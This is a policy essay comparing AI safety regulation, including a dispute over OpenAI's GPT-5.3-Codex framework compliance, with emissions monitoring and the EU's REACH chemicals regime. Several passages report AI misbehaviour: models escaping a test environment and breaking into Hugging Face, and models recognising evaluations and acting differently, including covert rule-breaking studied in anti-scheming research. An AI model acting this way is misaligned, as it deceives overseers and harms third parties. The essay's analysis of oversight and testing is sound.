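Chemicals regulation provides some of the best evidence on whether compulsory planning changes conduct. By the 1990s, 14 American states had laws requiring factories to plan how to use or release less of certain toxic substances. Massachusetts, for example, did not require factories to carry out their plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants in the Toxics Release Inventory and compared the changes in those states with the changes elsewhere. Plants under a planning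 law cut their releases by about 30% more than the others, and they were more likely to change production to create less waste. The advantage lasted about six years and then faded.

Plants in every state had to publish their releases, so publicity alone cannot explain the difference. But states that passed planning laws may also have been putting other pressure on polluters, and the inventory consists of the plants' own figures, many of them estimates. The result is still encouraging, given that the laws required plants only to produce written plans.

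Plans like these may achieve less in AI. A factory that studies its waste often finds chemicals that it paid for and threw away, so acting on its plan saves money. An AI developer that studies its risks is more likely to find reasons to delay a release or add safeguards, both of which cost money. If factories made the cheap improvements first, that could also explain why the effect of their plans faded.

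California also made the plan binding, which gives AI developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer breaks the law if it promises more than it delivers, so promising less is legally safer. A factory in Massachusetts could write an ambitious plan without this risk, because it faced no penalty for falling short.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of a binding framework came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework.

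OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's abilities in several areas as High or, for the worst dangers, Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A High rating in cybersecurity calls for tighter security and measures against misuse by outsiders. If OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, the rating also calls for safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

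The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model that is both dangerous at hacking and able to work alone for long stretches, which OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. It said it had clarified this in the system card. It also said the safeguards were unnecessary because its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

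Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought they were clear. He accused OpenAI of neither following its plan nor updating it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some independent support. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary, lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably" and a footnote. But OpenAI could have spotted the ambiguity too, and under SB 53 it could simply have amended the framework and published its reasons. Instead, it explained what its commitment meant in the same document that reported whether it had met that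 commitment.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in cybersecurity, but it applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and OpenAI could not rule the rating out. On autonomy, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. It relied on substitute tests and treated the lack of a positive result as enough to leave the safeguards off. SB 53 does not require developers to handle uncertainty consistently.

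California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public does not know whether anyone with legal authority examined the claim. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires developers to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it. Publication did let outsiders compare the promise with the release within a few days, and the law turned what would once have been a complaint about broken promises into a possible offence. But the law could not settle what the promise meant, and the company that wrote it had a strong incentive to choose the less demanding interpretation.

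In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models had worked on their own for days, which seemed to meet the condition OpenAI had set in February. Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

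Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The definition of Critical was also open to dispute. One route to that rating requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. When Nolan asked whether the models met the standard, OpenAI did not answer, but it promised a technical report after its review. OpenAI announced that it had begun monitoring a later model, Astra, for misalignment wherever the model acts as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

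If a company can choose which of its documents counts as its legal framework, promises that appear only in its other documents may not bind it under SB 53. OpenAI, for example, has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the state laws' thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage and covers what the EU calls systemic risks.

### Transparency first or minimum standards

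SB 53's defenders see its lack of minimum standards as a strength while knowledge is changing this fast. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets governments act while they are still learning. Developers try different safeguards and publish the evidence, officials check it, and legislators later write rules based on what worked. Carnegie's experts still want California to make further changes, such as ensuring that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

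The tests in system cards give this argument some support. By early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached all of OpenAI's thresholds for a High cyber rating, but OpenAI still considered the tests insufficient to prove the rating was right. If legislators had written those tests into law a year earlier, developers would now be legally required to run tests that no longer distinguish between strong models.

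Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had criticized SB 53 as a model for federal law, argues for minimum standards in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It argues that if companies define safety on their own terms, there are no standards. Under SB 53, a developer can comply fully by writing a weak plan and following it, and can revise the plan if it becomes inconvenient.

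ARI's blueprint for a federal law would keep the developer's framework but have a regulator decide whether it is good enough. Every framework would have to cover five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- hacking
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger and why the tests are sufficient. It would have to define its thresholds as test results or model behaviour and state when it would notify the government. Examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum, two questions that SB 53 does not separate.

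Under such a law, a threshold based on test results would have left less room to argue over whether the safeguards applied in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. ARI also proposes that a developer halt further development or release while people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. That rule would have given OpenAI a strong reason to settle the meaning of its wording in advance.

To avoid locking in premature rules, ARI proposes that the regulator revise the standards in regular cycles, drawing on developers' own practice and independent research. The safety margin could never fall below the one set in the previous cycle, and this is the weakest part of the plan. Regulators could relax a technical requirement as the science improved, but only if they could show that the public would be no less safe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that. A useless test might stay in the standards for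 years because no one could prove it useless. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which limits the damage, though AI can change a great deal in that time.

Having no written standard also carries a risk. ARI writes that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers already have to meet some standard without knowing what it requires.

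On 7 December 2026 California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would add substantive requirements to SB 53. According to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. That would close the gap in the quarterly summaries, where a developer that has assessed nothing has nothing to report. The state would place evaluators inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain a critical safety incident. The bill would also shorten the deadlines for reporting incidents and strengthen whistleblower protections.

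AB 1 would also change who has to comply. It would count a developer as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, which would bring in a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who enthusiastically supports the bill, notes in *RTFB* that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. He reports that the state's Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta are among its sponsors. Bonta enforces SB 53, so his support suggests that he finds his present powers too weak. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and let the state limit the share of computing that developers devote to AI research. Both bills are early in the legislative process and may change a great deal.

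Carnegie's experts expect disclosure to lead to firmer rules, and ARI would base its rules partly on what developers disclose. But the two sides disagree about whether the public can safely wait for firmer rules, and whether documents that companies write themselves will provide good enough evidence to base rules on. The GPT-5.3-Codex case supports ARI on the second point, because vague frameworks make it hard to learn which safeguards a company used, let alone whether they worked.

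A state could require developers to write precise frameworks without setting a minimum level of safety. It could order them to name their tests, define their terms and give the score that triggers each safeguard, while letting them choose that score. Readers could then see when a plan was weak, and it would be easier to prove that a developer had broken a promise. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make. New York's new office may be able to require this detail by regulation once the RAISE Act takes effect.

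## Measuring what is reported

Even a framework that names its tests and trigger scores is useful only if the tests measure the danger. Climate regulators have had two decades of practice with a quantity that is easier to measure. A power plant in the EU's emissions trading system owes one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so an error in the count costs somebody money.

### From fuel to tonnes

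Under the rules explained in the European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), the operator of a plant must write a monitoring plan before it starts measuring its emissions. The plan describes the plant's meters, fuel sampling, laboratory analyses and calculations. A national authority must approve the plan before the operator uses it, and must also approve any significant change. Inspectors may visit to check that the meters on site match the ones in the plan.

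An operator can measure the gas in the chimney directly or calculate it from the fuel. The section on the reporting chain used a simplified version of the calculation. The full version for a fossil fuel is:

emissions = fuel quantity × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The fuel quantity usually comes from a meter or from invoices. An operator using invoices also has to account for changes in its coal stock. A plant that starts the year with 10,000 tonnes in stock, buys 105,000 and ends with 15,000 has burned 100,000. The energy content is the heat in each tonne of fuel, in gigajoules (GJ), and the emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per gigajoule. The oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. Operators may set it to 1, which can overstate their emissions but not understate them.

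The formula includes energy because coal varies much more in energy per tonne than in carbon per unit of energy. In the default values of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), a tonne of anthracite (a hard coal) contains more than twice as much energy as a tonne of lignite (a soft brown coal), but their emission factors differ by less than 3%.

Suppose a plant burns 100,000 tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal, and its laboratory measures 25 GJ per tonne. With the default emission factor of 0.0946 tonnes of carbon dioxide per GJ, its emissions are:

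100,000 × 25 × 0.0946 × 1 = 236,500 tonnes

If the plant used the EU's default energy content of 25.8 GJ per tonne instead of its laboratory's result, it would report about 244,100 tonnes of CO2. EPA Ireland's *ETS2 CO2 Emission Factors 2024 v25.03*, a list for a separate trading system, gives 27.84 GJ for bituminous coal, which would raise the total to about 263,400 tonnes. All three energy values are official or carefully measured, but the resulting totals differ by up to 27,000 tonnes for the same coal, so the regulator wants to know in advance which value the plant will use.

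The rules also limit how uncertain the fuel figure may be. They set four levels of accuracy, called tiers, each defined by a range that should contain the true value with 95% confidence. For the example plant, the tiers work out as follows, using the price of €80 per tonne that the rules assume when they weigh the cost of better equipment:

| Tier | Permitted uncertainty in the fuel figure | Effect on reported emissions | Value at €80 per tonne |
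| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±17,700 tonnes | €1.4 million |
| 2 | ±5% | ±11,800 tonnes | €946,000 |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±5,900 tonnes | €473,000 |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±3,500 tonnes | €284,000 |

Bigger emitters must measure more accurately. A plant of this size has to meet tier 4 for its main fuel unless it shows that doing so is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Under the rules, a cost is unreasonable if it exceeds the plant's annual emissions multiplied by the gain in accuracy and by €80. For the example plant, reducing uncertainty from 2.5% to 1.5% gives a limit of €189,200 a year, so it has to buy the better scale if that costs less.

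The operator reports a single figure for each calendar year because it has to give up a specific number of permits, not a range such as 236,500 plus or minus 2.5%. An outside verifier checks the report, which is due by 31 March, and the operator gives up its permits by 30 September. If the operator sends no report, or the verifier rejects it, the authority makes its own estimate and errs on the high side, so an operator can't expect to save money by failing to report.

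### When someone else measures

The calculation works well for coal because nearly all the carbon that enters a boiler leaves as carbon dioxide. But methane, the main component of natural gas, escapes through leaks that invoices don't record, so the calculation works badly for it. The US government's inventory has relied heavily on counting wells and equipment and multiplying the counts by average leak rates.

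Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, checked that approach using measurements from aircraft. They combined 15 aerial surveys covering six regions that produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas, and used simulations to estimate leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. They estimated that methane equal to 2.95% of gas production escaped. The government's figure was 1.01%, according to the New England News Collaborative (2024).

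The error varied by region. In the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, the estimates matched or fell below the government's, as Technology Networks reported, while the worst region lost 9.63% of its gas. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of all well-site emissions. An average leak rate based on a sample of ordinary wells will miss most of those emissions. Aircraft can miss some too, because, as Eos noted, many large sources last only a short time and two surveys of the same field may find different ones. An error this large can occur without anyone cheating. Stanford climate scientist Rob Jackson, who was not involved, told the Associated Press (2024) that researchers had been finding such gaps for more than a decade and that nothing had changed.

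Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests. Regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern. In 2013, West Virginia University engineers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat had both passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

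For more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It confessed in September 2015, after California's regulator had repeated the tests and officials had threatened not to approve the next year's models. Software in about 11 million cars worldwide could detect a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during one. The engineers found this because they measured the cars under conditions the software did not recognise as a test. Repeating the official test would not have revealed it, however accurate the instruments.

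A predictable timetable can have a similar effect. Many American air monitors run only one day in six, on a calendar published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare the air near these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap came from cleaner air on monitored days, when cities also issued more air quality warnings. It was small on average but larger when a city was at risk of breaking federal limits.

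Local officials in China, whose careers depended partly on air quality, once controlled the readings that they sent to the central government. China then switched to monitors that transmitted data automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 monitoring stations. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% at once and stayed higher, although satellites showed no matching change in the air. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the old figures had led people to protect themselves too little. Officials could still tamper with the automatic monitors, and in 2016 some in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the inlets.

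In each of these four cases, the evidence came from an instrument that the people responsible for the original figure did not control. The comparison also needed a shared unit. Satellite readings can be checked against those from a ground station only because both measure particles in the air.

### Looking for a unit of AI safety

AI risk has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to the tonne used for emissions. The state laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and financial damage, so the natural unit would be expected harm, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. Insurers can estimate expected harm from house fires because thousands of houses burn every year. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe as the laws define it, so estimates of the probability that one will rest mostly on judgment.

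Training operations can be counted, but they measure what went into a model. The length of task a model can complete is closer to what regulators want to know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result is given in minutes or hours with a margin of error, and can be tracked from one model to the next. But it measures ability at one kind of work, and doesn't show how well a model is guarded.

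For misuse, one could try to copy the emissions formula:

harmful answers = dangerous requests × share that the model answers

If people make a million dangerous requests a year and the model answers 0.1% of them, it gives 1,000 harmful answers. Both the number of requests and the share answered are hard to obtain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, let alone how often they ask for something dangerous. The share answered also differs from an emission factor, because someone who is refused can rephrase the request until the model answers. A developer that measures the share on a fixed list of requests will therefore probably underestimate it. Harmful answers also can't be added up like tonnes of emissions, because one working recipe for a poison matters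 more than a thousand useless ones.

Developers have no common unit, so they report a collection of test scores, and readers have to work out what each one means. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure how much developers publish about those tests and other topics.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. In the latest edition, published in December 2025, 34 points cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

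The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for the same information. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then reply, and the replies raised the average score by almost 10 points.

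That increase gives some idea of the measurement error, as do the differences between what the agent and the researchers found. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 items, and missed information that they had found on 8. A company that doesn't cooperate may therefore score lower partly because its disclosures are hard to find.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed how much computing their final training run used, which is the quantity that decides whether the state laws apply. The developers whose models are among the largest, according to outside estimates, were the least open about it.

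The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency seems to have risen and then fallen. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers raised the standard for several items, and of the 100 items, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. They also added four companies, without which the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and half as many companies agreed to write reports. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). The new criteria are unlikely to fully explain such large drops. Nobody scored the same year under both sets of criteria, so it is impossible to say how much of the average fall was real.

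The companies chose the models as of May 2025, before the American state laws, so the scores can serve as a baseline for judging those laws later. The scores measure openness, so a company with a dangerous model could still score 95. But the index has had some influence on what companies reveal. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their model weights against theft, which was the weakest subject in the earlier study of the White House commitments. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index.

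### Why test results are hard to compare

Developers mostly choose which tests to publish. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index reported tests of what their models can do. Good results on these tests, such as a high coding score, help to sell the models. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. A worrying result, on biological weapons for example, can create legal problems for the developer.

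Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to rerun their tests of ability, and only IBM did so for its tests of risk. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work, but none of it is reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers must also draw on other kinds of evidence, partly because there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

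Even two developers that use the same test may get incomparable results, because a score depends on how hard the tester tries. Testers can let the model search the web, give it programming tools, train it further on similar problems or allow it more attempts. This work is called elicitation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. A developer that allows one attempt per system will report a score of about 10%. With 20 attempts the chance of at least one success is:

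1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

The developer could truthfully report 10% or 88% for the same model. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the second number.

Choices about how to test a model can greatly change its reported score. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test run by Epoch AI. The released version solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power per answer, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI first tested. These differences could explain the gap without any false statement by OpenAI.

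In that case the developer wanted a high score, so it had good reason to try hard. On a test for a dangerous ability, a low score lets the developer release the model with fewer safeguards, so it has a reason to stop early. A reader who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model is harmless or the developer didn't test it thoroughly.

Scores from small tests are also imprecise. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on web hacking, compared with 87% for the previous model, but the test had only 34 challenges. If those are treated as a random sample of possible challenges, the 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. A coal plant's scale with that much uncertainty would not meet even the lowest EU tier.

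Models can often detect when they are being tested, which is the problem closest to Volkswagen's. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which made testing before release less reliable.

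Test results can be misleading if a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that this happens. The researchers trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the researchers could not say how much.

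Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests as an unintended side effect of training. A developer can therefore publish misleading results in good faith, and a regulator can't rely on finding a guilty engineer or an incriminating line of code.

### What carries over from emissions monitoring

Approval in advance would deal with several of these problems. Before testing a model, a developer could give the regulator a plan that names the tests, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the score that triggers each safeguard. The developer could no longer pick the most flattering test after seeing the results, and officials could compare two developers with similar plans. No American state law requires this. California lets a developer change its framework and justify the change afterwards, whereas a coal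 plant needs permission before it makes a significant change to its method.

An AI test can become too easy within a year, whereas a boiler burns the same way for decades, so an approval process that takes months would leave AI developers running obsolete tests. The EU partly solves this problem for its plants by having an operator that is unsure whether the authority will accept a new method run the old and new ones side by side until it gets a decision. AI developers could do the same whenever they replace a test, by giving both versions to at least one model. The results would show how scores on the old test relate to scores on the new one, which is the information missing from the transparency index.

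Developers could also copy the practice of stating uncertainty, with little effort. They could report how many tasks a test contained, how many attempts the model had and the resulting margin of error. This would stop readers from taking a 3-point difference seriously, but it would cover only the uncertainty that comes from chance. The larger part comes from abilities that testers failed to draw out, which makes results understate what the model can do. A successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, while a failed one may only mean that the tester gave up too soon, so a symmetrical margin such as "plus or minus 2.5%" would be misleading.

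For that kind of doubt, the EU's treatment of missing reports is a better guide than its tiers. If a plant supplies no acceptable figure, the authority assumes a high one. A regulator could likewise presume that a model has a dangerous ability until the developer provides good evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI applied such a presumption to GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not to its autonomy. Applying it to all dangerous abilities would give developers a reason to improve their tests, since a weak test would no longer help them avoid safeguards. It would also sometimes force them to guard against abilities that a model doesn't have, and the regulator would have to decide how much unnecessary protection is acceptable. The EU can use the price of a tonne of carbon to calculate whether a better scale is worth buying, but nobody has a comparable price for a more accurate test of whether a model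 can help to make a weapon.

Independent measurement is harder to apply to AI. A satellite can measure a factory's emissions without the factory's permission. Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, but only the developer can grant access to an internal one. Outside testers who use a well-known set of questions would also repeat the mistake of regulators who tested Volkswagen's cars with a predictable laboratory procedure. The equivalent of testing a car on the road is to examine what a model does in real use, at times and on tasks that the developer doesn't choose. Anthropic's published analysis of a million consumer conversations shows that this is technically possible, but Anthropic held the records and did the analysis, so the study was closer to self-reporting. For such a check to be independent, an outsider would have to select the sample, with protections for users' privacy.

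The sample would need to be large. If dangerous behaviour is as concentrated as methane leaks, a model might act well in nearly every conversation and cause most of its harm in a few. If it does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, an inspector who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The inspector would therefore also have to search the kinds of task where trouble is most likely.

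Emissions trading depends on a total, which has no counterpart in AI. The EU can cap the combined emissions of thousands of plants because their tonnes add up, regardless of which plants make the cuts. An AI regulator can't add one model's hacking score to another's refusal rate, or let one developer's strong safeguards offset a rival's weak ones. It has to judge each model separately, on several measures that may conflict.

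## Safety data as a condition of sale

When a power plant files no acceptable emissions figure, the authority assumes a high one and the plant keeps running. The EU's REACH regulation is stricter. A company may not make or import a chemical in quantity until it has registered the chemical with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). EU officials call this principle "no data, no market". *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*, a paper on chemical testing, explains that it puts the burden of proof on companies. They have to identify the risks of their substances and show how customers can use them safely.

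Each tonnage band adds to the data required in the bands below it, according to *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data added at this level |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, a first test for effects on reproduction, harm to fish, a chemical safety report |
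| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, harm to unborn offspring, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| Over 1,000 | Harm to unborn offspring in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction |

A small-volume chemical can have a complete REACH dossier that leaves its long-term effects unknown. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* examined more than 20,000 registered substances and found that only 19% had data on every area of health concern. For 62%, the data covered only short-term exposure, allergic reactions and genetic damage.

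### One substance from registration to restriction

Suppose a company plans to make 150 tonnes of a solvent a year. Several other companies also make it, so they all file most of the hazard data jointly. REACH lets them leave out a test if they can justify it, or use results from a chemically similar substance, a method called read-across. The companies have no study of whether the solvent harms unborn offspring, so they use one on a related solvent.

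ECHA first runs a completeness check to confirm that the dossier contains every required item. It issues a registration number only if nothing is missing, as Sanchez Saez (2015) told companies on the agency's behalf in *Updated completeness check*. The company can start selling once it has its number.

Some years later, ECHA may select the solvent for a compliance check, in which its scientists assess whether the data meet the legal requirements. They find that the two solvents are not similar enough and draft a decision ordering a new study. The company can comment and national authorities can propose changes. Once the decision is final, the company might have two years to deliver the results, and it keeps selling the solvent the whole time. If it ignores the order, ECHA refers the case to national authorities.

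If the new study finds birth defects in rats, ECHA or a national government can propose a restriction, ranging from a rule on safe handling to a near-total ban (Linklaters, *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation*). The burden of proof then moves back to officials, who must show that the solvent poses an unacceptable risk. The Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, and six more are in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). One restriction can cover a large family of chemicals, but 11 is still few compared with 20,000 registered substances.

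REACH also has an authorisation procedure, which comes closer to real approval. Companies must apply for permission to keep using certain highly hazardous substances. The procedure has been so slow that the European Ombudsman found maladministration by the Commission.

### What the completeness check lets through

Software does much of the completeness check. It can confirm that the box for a developmental toxicity study contains an entry in the right format, but it can't distinguish a careful explanation for skipping the study from a meaningless sentence, or detect that someone has copied in results for a different chemical. *ECHA Delivers the First Results of Enhanced Completeness Check*, by the consultancy CIRS, advises companies to run the automatic part themselves before filing, which also lets them edit a dossier until it passes.

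ECHA (2011) announced that 20,175 of the 20,723 dossiers companies submitted by the first deadline in 2010, or 97%, had received registration numbers. After a dispute over separately filed dossiers for charcoal, the agency later prepared to reopen about 700 registrations and recheck whether the information in its database was "meaningful", according to AgroPages' *ECHA to review completeness of registrations*.

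Since June 2016, ECHA staff have checked some items by hand, and in 2020 they began checking the chemical safety report too. This makes it harder to get an empty answer through. But according to ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024), even the manual check "does not assess the quality of information", so a plausible but wrong answer can still get a registration number. Today's language models could read every dossier for meaning, though companies could use the same models to write convincing filler.

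### How good the dossiers were

The best independent evidence comes from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which reviewed registrations for the national environment agency (UBA). *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) evaluated 1,814 dossiers for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes a year, the group with the strictest requirements. It found that 58% failed to meet the requirements, 42% needed a closer look, and one dossier clearly met them all.

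This was a demanding test, because a dossier failed if it fell short on any one of eight subjects, such as mutations or harm to aquatic life. Most of the failing dossiers had problems with only one or two. In the second part of *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) examined the unresolved cases and found inadequate data in 12% to 61% of dossiers, depending on the subject. Companies often gave weak reasons for skipping tests or borrowing data. In 28% of the key studies, the laboratory had tested something that the reviewers did not consider the same as the registered substance, a problem that software would miss if it only looked for a completed study.

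Smaller-volume chemicals had similar problems. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in the third part of *REACH Compliance*, looked at chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes and found that on average 24% of the entries on a subject were inadequate. They could not reach a conclusion on another 31%. A failure rate of 24% per subject sounds much better than one good dossier in 1,814, but the errors add up. If each of eight subjects had an independent 24% chance of failing, the share of dossiers with no failures would be:

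0.76^8 = 0.11

About 89% of dossiers would then have at least one gap. The true share would be lower if the failures were concentrated in the same dossiers, and higher if some unresolved entries were also inadequate.

ECHA also found gaps in most of the dossiers it checked itself. The Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation, reported that ECHA asked for more information in 151 of 222 cases in 2017 and in 211 of 286 in 2018. In 2021, 93% of the dossiers that received a full check needed more data on long-term effects, according to *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers*, by the law firm Kennedys. These figures overstate how often the average dossier has gaps, because ECHA picks substances of concern and dossiers that look incomplete. The German reviewers didn't select dossiers on suspicion, but they used a different method, so the two sets of figures can't be combined.

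When ECHA did demand data, it usually got them. In ECHA figures published by the BfR, 1,235 of 1,442 concluded evaluations (86%) ended with compliant information. The tally leaves out companies that were still arguing or testing, but it suggests that most companies could have supplied the data in the first place.

### From 5% to 20%

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum to 20%. By the end of 2023 the agency had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21%, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

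A company that skips a test has to weigh the saving against the chance of a check. Suppose the test costs €100,000 and the only consequence of being caught is having to do it after all. With random checks on 5% of dossiers, skipping it costs €5,000 on average, and with checks on 20% it costs €20,000. Both are far cheaper than doing the test. To remove the advantage, the regulator would have to add a fine:

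fine needed = cost of test × (1 − chance of a check) ÷ chance of a check

The fine would have to be €1.9 million with 5% checked and €400,000 with 20% checked. Checking the higher share therefore makes a realistic penalty much more effective, but has little effect without one. ECHA's checks are not random, so a company with an obvious gap faces an above-average risk of being checked.

Checking has slowed since the agency met its target. It made 301 compliance checks in 2023 and 214 in 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). The 2025 checks covered nearly 1,200 dossiers, bringing the total checked to 16,100, or 23.5% of all dossiers. At that rate, ECHA would need more than 40 years to check the rest.

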